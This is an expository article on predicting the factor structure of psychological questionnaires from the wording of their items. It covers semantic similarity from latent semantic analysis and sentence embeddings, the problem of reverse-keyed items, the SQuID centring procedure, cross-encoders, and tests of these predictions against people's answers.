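# Predicting the Factor Structure of Questionnaires from the Wording of Their Items

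## Questionnaire items, factors and the similarity of sentences

Psychologists measure personality, values and attitudes largely with questionnaires. A questionnaire is a list of short statements or questions, called items, that respondents rate, typically on a scale of about five steps. Researchers cannot observe traits such as extraversion or benevolence directly, so they infer them from patterns in the answers. If people who agree with one item also tend to agree with another, the two items may well reflect the same trait. Researchers have found that they can predict a good part of these patterns from the wording of the items alone.

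The items "I change my mood a lot" and "I have frequent mood swings" both belong to the IPIP Big-Five Factor Markers, a public-domain inventory of 50 personality items. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026), a paper on software for analysing the wording of questionnaires, lists them among the inventory's near-paraphrases. People who agree with one will tend to agree with the other. One explanation is that some people have unstable moods and others don't, and both items pick up the difference. The other is that the sentences mean nearly the same thing, so anyone who accepts one and rejects the other comes close to contradicting themselves, whatever their moods are like.

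Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, give an extreme example of answers that correlate because of what the items mean. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will almost certainly rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same way. If people answer both items on different days of the week, their answers will correlate almost perfectly, but the correlation shows only that they know the order of the days. Their more realistic pair is "I like to work here" and "I do not want to quit this job". These items are less closely linked, since someone can like a job and still leave it for a better-paid one. A correlation between the answers could therefore reflect working life, the meaning of the English sentences, or both. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) also warns that similar items may draw similar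 answers even where the traits they are meant to measure do not really overlap.

People and sentences are two of several possible sources of a correlation between items. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five mechanisms. A common cause, such as a genetic disposition, may make some people both smile more and criticise less. One characteristic may affect another. The two descriptions may overlap in meaning. The rater may like the person rated, and so call her joyful and deny that she is jealous. Some raters also agree with most things put to them. Any mixture of the five can produce the same correlation, so the correlation alone doesn't show which mechanisms produced it.

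### From answers to factors

The response correlation of two items is the correlation between their ratings across respondents. It is 1 when the ratings rise and fall exactly together, around 0 when one rating doesn't help predict the other, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. A correlation matrix is a square table of the response correlations for every pair of items. The matrix below covers four items from the 50-item inventory. The correlations and loadings are invented.

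| Item | A | B | C | D | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "I change my mood a lot" | 1 | .60 | .00 | .04 | .80 | .00 |
| B. "I have frequent mood swings" | .60 | 1 | −.08 | −.03 | .75 | −.10 |
| C. "I am the life of the party" | .00 | −.08 | 1 | .56 | .00 | .80 |
| D. "I talk to a lot of different people at parties" | .04 | −.03 | .56 | 1 | .05 | .70 |

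A and B form one cluster and C and D form another, with correlations close to zero between the two. These clusters are visible by eye, but with 50 items they would not be, and factor analysis is needed to find them. It looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would account for all the correlations in the table. It also gives each item a loading on each factor, a number expressing how strongly the item reflects that factor.

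The loadings in the last two columns account for the correlations in a quite literal way. If the factors do not correlate with each other, the correlation between items *i* and *j* should equal

*r*(*i*, *j*) = λ(*i*, 1) × λ(*j*, 1) + λ(*i*, 2) × λ(*j*, 2),

where λ(*i*, 1) is the loading of item *i* on factor 1. For A and B this gives .80 × .75 + .00 × (−.10) = .60. For C and D it gives .00 × .05 + .80 × .70 = .56. Eight loadings for six correlations is no great saving, and with so few items other loadings would fit equally well. With 50 items and five factors, 250 loadings stand in for 1,225 correlations, and the summary begins to earn its keep.

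A researcher has to name the factor, since the calculation doesn't, and does so by reading the items. If items A and B are both about unstable moods, the researcher calls the factor neuroticism. People therefore rely on the meaning of the items at least twice, when they write them and when they interpret the result.

A reverse-keyed item is worded so that agreeing with it indicates less of the trait. For example, "I don't talk a lot" is a reverse-keyed item for extraversion. If it replaced item D, its loading on factor 2 might be −.60, and its correlation with "I am the life of the party" would then be about −.48. Researchers usually reverse the answers to such items before the analysis, replacing each answer *x* on a five-point scale with 6 − *x*, so that a high score always indicates more of the trait. Of the 50 items in the inventory, 18 are reverse-keyed.

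### From sentences to numbers

Predicting any of this from wording requires a numerical measure of how close two sentences are in meaning. Linguists of the 1950s, such as Zellig Harris, proposed that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. If they were right, a computer can estimate how similar two words are by counting where they occur, without a dictionary or any understanding of the words.

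A toy version shows the mechanism. Suppose that in some collection of texts "doctor" occurs 8 times in articles about hospitals and once in articles about concerts, "physician" 6 times and twice, and "guitarist" once and 7 times. Each word now has a pair of numbers, which one can draw as an arrow from the origin of a graph: (8, 1), (6, 2) and (1, 7). The arrows for "doctor" and "physician" point in nearly the same direction, while the arrow for "guitarist" points elsewhere. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, puts a figure on this:

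cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of **a** × length of **b**).

The cosine is (48 + 2) / (8.06 × 6.32), or about .98, for "doctor" and "physician", and about .26 for "doctor" and "guitarist". Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of how common a word is, so only the directions of the vectors matter.

Latent semantic analysis, the technique that Arnulf and colleagues used, starts from a table of this sort with many thousands of words and texts and compresses it to a few hundred dimensions. After the compression, two words can come out as similar even if they never occur in the same text, provided that they occur with similar words. *The Priest, the Sex Worker, and the CEO*, a study of motivation in different jobs, describes the result as a measure of how far two expressions are interchangeable in a language. In examples that Arnulf and colleagues give for whole phrases,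 the cosine is .80 between "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery", which share no words, but .01 between "the radius of spheres" and "the music of spheres", which share most of their words.

Newer language models process the words of a sentence in relation to one another instead of adding up numbers for each word. They produce one long list of numbers for the whole sentence, called its embedding. Developers train these models on pairs of texts so that sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Yanitski and Westbury used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which produces 4,096 numbers for each item. The cosine formula stays the same, but the sum has 4,096 products instead of two.

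In the 50-item inventory, Yanitski and Westbury found the highest cosine, .938, between "I get upset easily" and "I get irritated easily". The lowest was .394, so even statements on unrelated topics scored well above zero. "I am the life of the party" had a cosine of .63 with "I don't talk a lot", although people answer the two in opposite directions. Embeddings reflect whether two sentences share a topic much better than whether one contradicts the other, which is a problem for reverse-keyed items.

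### Two matrices of the same shape

Four items make six pairs, and 50 items make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. Each pair has a response correlation, and each pair also has a semantic similarity, the closeness in meaning of its two items as measured by the cosine of their embeddings. For the four items above, the two sets of numbers might look like this (the cosines are invented too):

| Pair | Response correlation | Semantic similarity |
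|---|---|---|
| A and B | .60 | .88 |
| C and D | .56 | .80 |
| A and C | .00 | .52 |
| A and D | .04 | .50 |
| B and C | −.08 | .53 |
| B and D | −.03 | .51 |

The levels differ, but the same two pairs stand out. The similarities can be arranged in a square matrix with ones down the diagonal. This matrix has the same rows, columns and symmetry as the correlation matrix, and factor analysis will run on either. It produces a response-based structure from the correlations and a wording-based structure from the similarities, which can then be compared factor by factor.

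The two matrices have quite different raw material, though. Response correlations come from variation between people. If every respondent gave the same rating to "I change my mood a lot", the item would have no correlation with anything, however rich its meaning. Semantic similarities come from the use of language. Arnulf and colleagues took theirs partly from newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and no respondent's answer went into them. (Current embedding models have read so much text that the reading may have included published questionnaires together with their scoring keys. Yanitski and Westbury concede that they cannot rule this out.)

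The matrices can disagree because their sources differ. Yanitski and Westbury cite a Japanese study of psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording. Presumably the same people tend to have both, but the two are described in different terms. Texts would reveal this link only if they also reported which complaints occur together.

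Neither matrix shows how strongly anyone endorses an item. Adding one point to every respondent's rating of "I have frequent mood swings" would not change its correlations with the other items, so a placid population and a volatile one could produce identical matrices. *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, which applies the wording approach to leadership surveys, states explicitly that wording predicts the relations between items but not the level of the scores. Similarly, the wording of a values questionnaire could correctly predict which values go together without showing which ones people consider important.

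A close match between meaning and answers can also be interpreted in more than one way, and psychologists were disputing how to interpret it well before language models. In 1979, the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade reviewed seven studies that compared three matrices for the same kinds of behaviour: how the behaviours went together when observers recorded them on the spot, how they went together when observers rated the same people from memory, and how similar their labels were in meaning. The ratings from memory matched the meanings closely (an average correlation of .75) but matched the recorded behaviour only weakly (about .25). Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that observers were imposing the structure of their language on the people they described, and that traits were largely a fiction.

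Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, attributed the apparent distortion of memory to the recording method. In such studies an observer typically assigned each act to the most salient category and gave the others a zero, so an act recorded as dominant scored zero for extraversion, even though the two descriptions overlap. When Romer and Revelle had observers rate behaviour on every category at once, the observers' initial understanding of the behaviour completely explained the link between meaning and memory. The apparent distortion returned when observers only picked a category. This is a good defence of memory but a weaker defence of traits as something independent of language, because on Romer and Revelle's account an observer needs the meanings of words to record behaviour at all.

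D'Andrade warned in 1965 that scientists easily mistake facts about language for facts about the world, and around the same time Coombs and Kao argued that factor analysis would always pick up an extra factor that came from the meaning of the items. For decades, checking such claims required asking people to judge similarity of meaning. *Constructing Personality Maps, Mapping Personality Constructs* did so for 60 trait adjectives and found that the judgments agreed substantially with the way people apply those adjectives to actual persons. The 2014 study by Arnulf and colleagues used algorithms instead, which predicted much of the pattern of answers in surveys about leadership and motivation but almost none of it in a personality test. *Semantic Algorithms in the Assessment of Attitudes and Personality* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of such work. Sentence embeddings,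 which became practical around 2019, then replaced latent semantic analysis in much of the field and made such predictions feasible for personality inventories. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) extended the approach to questionnaires about human values.

The values case also matters for artificial intelligence, because researchers now give psychological questionnaires to language models and analyse the answers much as they would analyse people's. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), for instance, reduces the answers of 50 models on 45 questionnaires to a few underlying components. An embedding model, which answers no questionnaires, can use the wording of the items alone to produce much of the structure found in people's answers, where items about helping friends form one group and items about wealth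 and status form another. So if a language model's answers have the same structure, it is unclear whether this is evidence that the model has something like human values or only evidence of how well it has learned the language in which people wrote the items.

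## Computing the similarity of items, including opposites

How well wording appears to predict people's answers depends on the model used to turn the wording into numbers. Latent semantic analysis, the oldest model used here, converts a table of how often each word occurs in each text into a few hundred numbers per word. To compare two items, a researcher must first combine the numbers for the words in each item. The simplest way is to add them, which ignores word order. "I trust people but people do not like me" and "I like people but people do not trust me" contain the same words, so they get the same sum and a cosine of 1, even though they mean different things.

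These older methods also miss negation. The word "not" appears in texts on every subject, so we can learn little from where it occurs about how it changes a sentence. Yanitski and Westbury point out that the methods could not detect that an item is reverse-keyed. Arnulf and colleagues therefore corrected the signs of such items by hand, and used theory to assign the minus sign where they expected two whole scales to relate negatively.

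Word vectors, which became popular from 2013, are a better way to represent words as lists of numbers. Mikolov and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict which words appear near each other and used its internal weights as the vectors. GloVe, a method from 2014, computes vectors from counts of how often two words occur close together. Similarities between word vectors match people's judgments of how alike two words are nearly as well as people agree with one another. But an item is a sentence, and the simple way to get one vector for a sentence is to average the vectors of its words, which again discards their order. Better word vectors do not necessarily help. BERT, a language model, gives a word a different vector depending on the words around it, but when Reimers and Gurevych averaged its vectors in 2019, the results matched human judgments of sentence similarity less well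 than averaged GloVe vectors did.

Reimers and Gurevych solved this by training the model on pairs of sentences, so that training improves the vector for the whole sentence. Such sentence-embedding models turn an item, as written, into one embedding. Hommel and Arslan, in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, illustrate the gain with the word "party", whose numbers differ between "I am the life of the party" and "I always vote for the same party". Their starting model produces 768 numbers per item. Larger models produce more, though it is not clear that this helps. Yanitski and Westbury embedded their 50 personality items with three sizes of the same model, of roughly 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Items from the same domain (one of the five traits that the inventory covers) were more similar than items from different domains by an average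 of .077, .077 and .079, respectively.

Sentence embeddings also pick up features of an item that have nothing to do with the trait it measures. In Hommel and Arslan's starting model, "I often feel blue" has a cosine of .28 with "I feel that my life lacks direction", which belongs to the same depression scale. Its cosine with "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" is .26, presumably because both sentences contain "I often". Wulff and Mata, who built a similar model, remove the opening "I" from every item to reduce such effects. Some models also accept an instruction along with the text. As the instruction, *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* uses the sentences that introduce the questionnaire to human respondents. The questionnaire has a version about "him" and a version about "her", and the paper averages the two embeddings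 of each item. These decisions are all defensible, but each can change the similarities, and another team might have decided differently.

### Models that have learned from people's answers

One way to make a model ignore "I often" is to train it on people's responses. Hommel and Arslan collected data from 29 public repositories, each with the answers of at least 300 people, and computed the correlations between responses to different items. They then fine-tuned their sentence-embedding model on 74,339 pairs of items so that the cosine of two items' embeddings came close to the correlation between the answers. The resulting model, SurveyBot3000, predicts the response correlation of two items from their text, and does so much better than the model they started from.

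A model fine-tuned on people's answers no longer predicts from text alone in the strict sense. Hommel and Arslan describe their model's predictions as "based on nothing but semantic information contained in the items". That is true of what a user types in, but the model's parameters also reflect the answers of a great many respondents. Hommel and Arslan say that one aim of the fine-tuning was to "teach it about personality structure".

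To stop the model from succeeding by memory, they made sure that no item appeared in both the training data and the test data, which meant discarding more than half of their 204,424 pairs. The model therefore can't recall a test item, but it can still apply what it has learned about people. In the Japanese study of psychiatric symptoms, for instance, insomnia and physical complaints went together in people's answers but not in the wording. A model fine-tuned on such answers can place a new item about lying awake near a new item about stomach pains. That prediction may well be correct, and useful to a researcher who wants a forecast for a new questionnaire. But because the link between insomnia and pain is a fact about bodies, the prediction doesn't show how much of the questionnaire's structure is already in the language.

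Fine-tuning an embedding model on questionnaire answers deliberately brings in data from respondents. Ordinary embedding models are also trained partly on human judgments, such as whether two sentences mean the same, but the people who made those judgments were not reporting their own moods or values. A more serious problem is that the training text may include published questionnaires, but this is accidental, and researchers can try to rule it out by using new or reworded items.

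SurveyBot3000 receives no information about the response format, so it treats "disagree to agree" and "never to always" scales the same way. Most of its training data come from English-speaking Americans, so the correlations it has learned are those of that population.

### Models that process both items together

All the models so far are bi-encoders, which compute a vector for each item separately and then compare the vectors. A cross-encoder takes both items as a single input, so that each word of one can affect how the model processes each word of the other, and outputs a score for the pair. Depending on how the model was trained, the score can indicate how similar two sentences are, how relevant a passage is to a search query, or whether one sentence contradicts the other.

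A cross-encoder processes two items together, so it has to run once for each pair. With 50 items, that means 1,225 runs, compared with 50 for a bi-encoder, which runs once per item and leaves the similarities to be calculated from the resulting vectors. Wulff and Mata embedded 4,452 personality items in one of their studies, and a cross-encoder would have needed about 9.9 million runs to compare them all. A cross-encoder also produces no vector for a single item, so researchers cannot directly average the items of a scale or place an item on a map.

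Cross-encoder scores can also be inconsistent with one another. If item A has a cosine of .9 with B, and B has a cosine of .9 with C, then A and C cannot have a cosine of −.9, because no three vectors can be arranged that way. The same constraint holds for correlations between complete sets of answers. But a cross-encoder scores each pair separately, so it can produce all three numbers. Factor analysis needs a matrix that could have come from actual vectors or answers, so Yanitski and Westbury had to repair their matrix of cross-encoder scores before they could factor it.

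*Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* compared cross-encoders with bi-encoders built on the same three base models and found that processing two items jointly did not consistently improve accuracy. The paper's explanation is that cross-encoders do best when they match a short query to a long passage, whereas questionnaire items are all short and similar in form. But the study predicted only the size of each correlation and ignored its sign, so it could not show whether cross-encoders are better with opposites, where one would most expect an advantage.

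### Why opposites come out as similar

In the model that Hommel and Arslan started from, "I am the life of the party" has a cosine of .32 with "I make friends easily" and .35 with "I keep in the background". If we used these cosines to predict how people describe themselves, we would expect someone who agrees with the first item to be slightly more likely to say they keep in the background than to say they make friends easily.

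Cosine similarities between embeddings have two problems. First, they are too high overall. Embeddings encode many general features of language that nearly all sentences share, so they point in broadly the same direction and their cosines hardly ever fall below zero. Second, a method that infers meaning from context tends to put opposites near each other, because opposites occur in the same contexts. People write about hot and cold soup in much the same sentences, and about talkative and quiet guests in the same accounts of parties. Lowering all the similarities by the same amount would not separate the opposites.

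Yanitski and Westbury measured both effects by sorting the 1,225 item pairs in their inventory into three groups and comparing the similarities with the answers of 874,434 people. The response correlations in the table use the raw answers, without reversing the reverse-keyed items.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Mean response correlation | Mean semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain, keyed alike | 115 | .39 | .71 |
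| Same domain, keyed oppositely | 110 | −.34 | .58 |
| Different domains | 1,000 | .02 | .57 |

All 110 pairs in the middle row correlated negatively in people's answers, but their average similarity was about the same as that of pairs from different domains. The 95% interval for the difference included zero. The embeddings distinguished "I don't talk a lot" from a paraphrase of "I am the life of the party", since .58 is well below .71, but they placed the two about as far apart as unrelated items.

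Shared negation added to the problem. When Yanitski and Westbury factor-analyzed the similarities, ten of the 18 reverse-keyed items fell into a single factor, although they came from four domains. "I don't talk a lot" was grouped with "I am not interested in abstract ideas", apparently because both describe the absence of something.

Some researchers avoid the problem. Wulff and Mata dropped the sign and had their model predict only how strongly two items are related, regardless of direction. This helps a little for the data in the table, where the similarities correlate .53 with the absolute values of the response correlations and .46 with the signed values. But without the sign, items that express similar values look the same as items that express opposed ones, which is awkward for a theory about conflict between values. Jung and Seo rewrote the reverse-keyed items before embedding them,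 so that "I don't talk a lot" became "I talk a lot". They acknowledged that the rewording may have changed what the items mean. Their method also requires someone to know which items to rewrite.

### Multiplying by −1

The scoring key already records which items are reverse-keyed, so one remedy takes the missing sign from there. Guenole and colleagues proposed in 2025 to multiply the embedding of every reverse-keyed item by −1 before computing the cosines. This resembles the way researchers reverse the answers to such items, but the resemblance is misleading. Reversing a rating leaves the content of the item alone and turns only the scale around. Multiplying an embedding by −1 turns around every one of its numbers, including those that encode the topic and those that encode nothing more than being a short English sentence. Since

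cos(−**a**, **b**) = −cos(**a**, **b**)

holds whatever **b** is, the embedding of "I don't talk a lot" now points away from "I am the life of the party", as one would like, but also away from "I have excellent ideas" and from every other item that is not itself reverse-keyed.

With 18 reverse-keyed items and 32 others, the flip changes the sign of the similarity for 18 × 32 = 576 pairs. In 110 of them, both items belong to the same domain, and a negative value is correct. The flip spoils the other 466, about four times as many, which join items from different domains. Answers to such items hardly correlate on average, but the flip moves their similarities from around .57 to around −.57.

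The flip does even worse when the similarities are compared with correlations between reverse-scored answers, the comparison it seems designed for. After researchers reverse the answers to the reverse-keyed items, the 110 pairs correlate positively, by .34 on average, but the flip gives them an average similarity of −.58. The flip can make a similarity positive only if it was negative to begin with, and then it would have needed no correction. Yanitski and Westbury found that the flipped similarities correlated only .137 with the response correlations after reverse-scoring, compared with .434 for the unflipped similarities.

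Guenole and colleagues had more success with multiplying embeddings by −1 in one long personality inventory, where they averaged the flipped embeddings of several items before comparing the averages. The method worked less well in another, where one of the six traits consistently failed to appear. Flipping embeddings makes more sense in a model that already places opposites in opposite directions. Hommel and Arslan reverse items this way when they average the embeddings of a scale, but only after training their model to recognise opposition.

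### Training on contradiction

Hommel and Arslan trained the model to recognize opposites with sentences unrelated to questionnaires. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences, and people have judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Hommel and Arslan computed the cosine of every pair with the untrained model and put a minus sign in front of it if the pair had been judged a contradiction. For example, "The moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day" had a cosine of .46, so their new target was −.46. They then trained the model to reproduce these targets. This step relied only on the meaning of sentences, whereas the fine-tuning that followed also used response correlations.

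The final model was still biased towards positive values, even though it had been trained on contradictions and tens of thousands of real response correlations, many of them negative. In a test with new items, it predicted a positive correlation for 67% of the pairs, while 59% of the correlations in the data were positive. The sign was wrong for about 19% of its positive predictions and 16% of its negative ones. Any reader of the items could spot these errors, and Hommel and Arslan estimate that correcting the signs by hand would raise the correlation between predictions and data by .11.

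A cross-encoder can learn from the same kind of judgments without producing any embeddings. Yanitski and Westbury used one that estimates the probability that one item follows from the other and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is the first probability minus the second, so it ranges from −1 to 1. "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" score −1.00, which means that the estimated probability of a contradiction is close to 1. This identifies the items as opposites but may overstate how opposed they are, since some people are presumably the life of the party without talking much. The score reflects how likely the sentences are to conflict according to the model, whereas a response correlation measures how far people's answers actually diverge.

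Contradiction is also a narrower relation than the opposition found in questionnaires. Schwartz's theory of human values arranges values in a circle, with conflicting ones on opposite sides, and places conformity roughly opposite self-direction. Someone can still value both following rules and forming their own views. Acting on both may be difficult, but saying that one is important does not contradict saying that the other is, so there is no particular reason to expect a model that detects contradictions to give the pair a negative score. A values questionnaire may therefore need negative similarities even if none of its items have reversed wording.

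### Subtracting the average item

*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* addresses this case with a procedure called SQuID (Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials), which needs neither a scoring key nor any training. The idea is to remove what all the items of a questionnaire share, such as the repeated phrase "It is important to him", because it inflates their similarity and doesn't help distinguish them. The average of all the item embeddings should capture this common part, so SQuID subtracts the average from each embedding and computes the similarities from what is left.

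Four items with two numbers each are enough to work through it. Let the embeddings be A = (3, 1), B = (3, −1), C = (4, 0) and D = (2, 0). All four point broadly to the right. The cosine of A and B is

(3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8 / 10 = .80,

and the average of the four embeddings is (3, 0). After the subtraction, A becomes (0, 1) and B becomes (0, −1). One points straight up and the other straight down, so their cosine is now −1. If A and B stand for talkativeness and quietness, this is just what a researcher would have hoped for.

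Before the subtraction, C and D point in exactly the same direction, so their cosine is 1. Afterwards C is (1, 0) and D is (−1, 0), so their cosine is also −1. The subtraction has turned two items with the highest possible similarity into perfect opposites because the average lay between them. Many models rescale every embedding to length 1, in which case C and D would coincide and stay together, but embeddings that are merely very similar can still land on opposite sides of the average. In the extreme case of a questionnaire with only two items, the average lies halfway between them, so SQuID gives them a cosine of −1 even if the second is a close paraphrase of the first.

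This is no quirk of small examples. Write **u**₁, …, **u**ₙ for the embeddings of *n* items after the subtraction. Because each is a deviation from the average, they sum to zero. The inner product of that sum with itself, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers, must then be zero too:

0 = (**u**₁ + … + **u**ₙ) · (**u**₁ + … + **u**ₙ).

Multiplying out gives two kinds of terms. Each vector meets itself once, which yields its squared length, and each vector meets every other one. Moving the squared lengths to the other side leaves

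sum of **u**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ over all *i* ≠ *j* = −(|**u**₁|² + … + |**u**ₙ|²).

In the example, each of the four squared lengths is 1, so the right-hand side is −4. On the left, the pairs A and B, and C and D, each contribute −1 twice, once in each order, and the other pairs contribute 0, so the total is also −4.

Squared lengths cannot be negative, so the right-hand side is below zero unless all the embeddings are identical. At least one pair of items must therefore have a negative inner product, and so a negative cosine. If the centred vectors all have the same length, the average cosine between different items is exactly −1/(*n* − 1), or −.33 for four items and −.02 for 50. Any strong positive similarity among the 50 must then be offset by negative similarities elsewhere. This is true whatever the items mean. The centred embeddings of 50 sentences from a cookery book would also have some negative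 cosines, which would not show that any of the recipes are opposites.

The derivation weakens one argument for the method. To show that SQuID works beyond values, its developers applied it to three personality questionnaires, where the range of similarities widened by an average of 262%, 207% and 148%. They took this as a sign that the embeddings now captured opposing content. But removing a large common part from the embeddings of any set of sentences tends to spread the remaining similarities on both sides of zero. Evidence that the embeddings capture opposition can only come from whether the negative values fall on the pairs that people actually answer in opposite ways.

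Yanitski and Westbury checked the pattern on their inventory for SQuID and the other remedies. The last column of the table below gives the correlation between the similarities and the response correlations of the raw answers, over all 1,225 pairs of items.

| Treatment | Lowest similarity | Agreement with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | .39 | .456 |
| Reverse-keyed embeddings multiplied by −1 | −.78 | .444 |
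| SQuID | −.27 | .490 |
| Contradiction scores from a cross-encoder | −1.00 | .561 |

SQuID moved the lowest similarity from well above zero to well below it, but agreement with people's answers barely changed. One would expect this if the level of the similarities and the placing of opposites are separate problems. Subtracting the average mostly corrects the level, so if opposites and unrelated items both start near .58, both will tend to end up near zero. The cross-encoder did best, and it is the only one of the four that responds to contradiction itself, but this is one analysis of 50 items. The differences are reported without a margin of error, and the interval for the first row alone runs from .34 to .58. SQuID reproduced much more of the pattern in people's answers on the values questionnaire that its developers mainly used to test it. The developers concede that reverse-keyed items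 need further work and that it is unclear what "reversing" an embedding would mean.

Subtracting the average also has two side effects. The similarity of two items comes to depend on which other items are in the questionnaire, since adding or removing an item shifts the average. And because the centred vectors sum to zero, any 49 of them in a 50-item questionnaire determine the fiftieth, whereas factor analysis assumes that each item has something the others do not share. This conflict probably explains why Yanitski and Westbury found the SQuID matrix a poor basis for factor analysis.

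### The same subtraction applied to respondents

Researchers who study values have long used a correction that looks quite different. Some people rate nearly everything as important, while others give few high ratings. Without a correction, all values tend to correlate positively, because the generous raters score high on each of them. Researchers therefore commonly subtract each person's average across all items from that person's ratings. The adjusted ratings show what someone considers more or less important than other things.

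Now let two respondents rate four items. The ratings are invented.

| Item | Embedding | Ratings by respondents 1 and 2 | Result of either subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 and 4 | (0, 1) |
| B | (3, −1) | 3 and 2 | (0, −1) |
| C | (4, 0) | 4 and 3 | (1, 0) |
| D | (2, 0) | 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) |

Each respondent has an average rating of 3, and subtracting it leaves precisely the vectors that SQuID left. The reason is that the two procedures are one operation. Write *x*(*i*, *j*) for the number that belongs to item *i* in column *j*. Both replace it with

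*x*(*i*, *j*) − (*x*(1, *j*) + … + *x*(*n*, *j*)) / *n*,

the number minus the average of its column over all *n* items. In one case a column holds the ratings of one person, in the other it holds one dimension of the embedding. The ratings by respondent 2 are three points higher throughout than the second numbers of the embeddings, and this makes no difference, because the subtraction removes anything that a column adds equally to every item. It removes a person's general enthusiasm and the common part of the items' wording in the same way.

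An ordinary correlation subtracts from each item its own average across all columns. When Yanitski and Westbury did this to their embeddings, no similarity changed by more than .001.

Subtracting each respondent's average from their answers is the same operation, so it also guarantees negative numbers. The covariances between different items must then sum to minus the sum of the variances, and some values will appear to conflict with others whatever people think. The effect can be small. Schwartz's refined theory distinguishes 19 values, and if the scores for all of them vary equally, the average correlation between two values has to be −1/18, or about −.06. When a study compares similarities from SQuID with correlations between answers corrected this way, both sets must contain negative numbers, so finding some in each is no evidence that the two agree. Stronger evidence would be negative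 numbers for the same pairs, for example if both sets have them for conformity and self-direction but not for conformity and security.

The SQuID paper treats each dimension of an embedding as the equivalent of one human rater. This works for the arithmetic, but a respondent is a person drawn from some population, and one can ask what that person meant by a 5. A single dimension has no comparable meaning of its own, because rotating the axes of the whole space changes the numbers in every embedding without changing any of the cosines.

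## Checking the predictions against people's answers

To check these predictions, researchers record two numbers for each pair of items: the value predicted from the wording and the correlation between people's answers. They then correlate the predicted values with the observed correlations. The resulting correlation, whose cases are pairs of items rather than people, measures how accurate the predictions are. For the six pairs in the invented example about moods and parties, the accuracy is .98.

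Squaring the accuracy gives the share of variance that the predictions and the response correlations have in common. An accuracy of .59 means 35% shared variance, and .84 means 71%. Some papers give the accuracy itself and others give its square, usually written *R*², so a value of .79 means a much closer match if it is the square.

### Leadership surveys and a personality test

Arnulf and colleagues made such comparisons in 2014 with four Norwegian samples. Besides latent semantic analysis, they used an algorithm based on WordNet, a dictionary-like database that linguists compiled by hand. They then used regression to weight the similarity scores so that they matched the response correlations as closely as possible.

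| Questionnaires | Respondents | Variance explained by wording | With scale membership added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1,649 employees of a financial company | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership, motivation, work outcomes | 255 employees of a government research agency | 53% | 68% |
| Leadership, commitment, job satisfaction, work outcomes | 981 employees of the armed forces | 47% | 87% |
| NEO-FFI, a personality inventory | 5,332 business students | 0.4% | – |

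The algorithms worked on English text while the respondents answered in Norwegian, so the match in the leadership surveys can't be due to the sound or spelling of particular words. It has to come from something that is preserved in translation, most likely meaning.

The last column is less impressive than it looks. Scale membership records which scale, or group of items scored together, each item belongs to. When Arnulf and colleagues added it, the average predicted correlation for each combination of scales matched the observed average to two decimal places. They describe this as obtaining "correlations identical to those of human subjects". But a regression with a separate term for each combination of scales always reproduces each combination's average exactly, even if random numbers replace the similarity scores.

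In the column for wording alone, overfitting is a minor worry, because only a handful of weights were fitted to the 990 pairs in the first sample. The signs of the correlations are a bigger concern. In the armed forces sample, the average response correlations between positively related scales ranged from .10 to .68, but the predictions for them ranged only from .27 to .45. All the negative averages involved the intention to quit, and the predictions for those were between −.16 and −.22. Wording thus separated positive from negative correlations quite well but distinguished poorly within each group. However, the researchers had presumably supplied the minus signs, as they did in the leadership questionnaire, so the 47% is partly due to them and not to wording alone.

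The predictions were useless for the personality inventory. The regression predicted .04 or .05 for every average response correlation between and within the five traits, while the actual averages ranged from −.10 to .28. On this evidence, wording predicted how people answer questions about their work but not how they describe themselves. Later studies with sentence embeddings, most of them on personality items, have since shown that wording does predict how people describe themselves.

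### Predictions registered before the data

Hommel and Arslan ran the most careful of these tests. They trained their model, SurveyBot3000, on people's answers to other items. In a pilot study it reached accuracies of .69 and .71 on two sets of held-out pairs, and they also tested it on 87,153 pairs from a separate dataset. Based on the pilot, they expected an accuracy of .71 for pairs of items and .89 for pairs of scales.

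The researchers then publicly recorded the model's predictions for a new set of items before anyone had answered them, and recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Reviewers had already approved the plan. This order prevented the researchers from trying several models or analyses and reporting only the one that happened to fit. The accuracy was .59 for pairs of items and .84 for pairs of scales. The model also predicted each scale's reliability, which is roughly how consistently its items measure the same thing, with an accuracy of .84. Predictions for pairs of items were off by .17 on average, and by more where the correlation was moderate.

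When the correlation falls from .71 to .59, the shared variance falls from 50% to 35%. So on new items, a model trained on tens of thousands of response correlations leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained.

These accuracies include an adjustment for sampling error. If 400 people answer two unrelated items, the correlation in that sample will typically miss zero by about .05, and no text model could predict in which direction. Even perfect predictions would therefore fall short of an accuracy of 1. Suppose that the true correlations have a standard deviation of .15 across pairs. Their variance is then .0225, sampling error adds .0025, and the highest accuracy anyone could reach is

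√(.0225 / (.0225 + .0025)) = .95.

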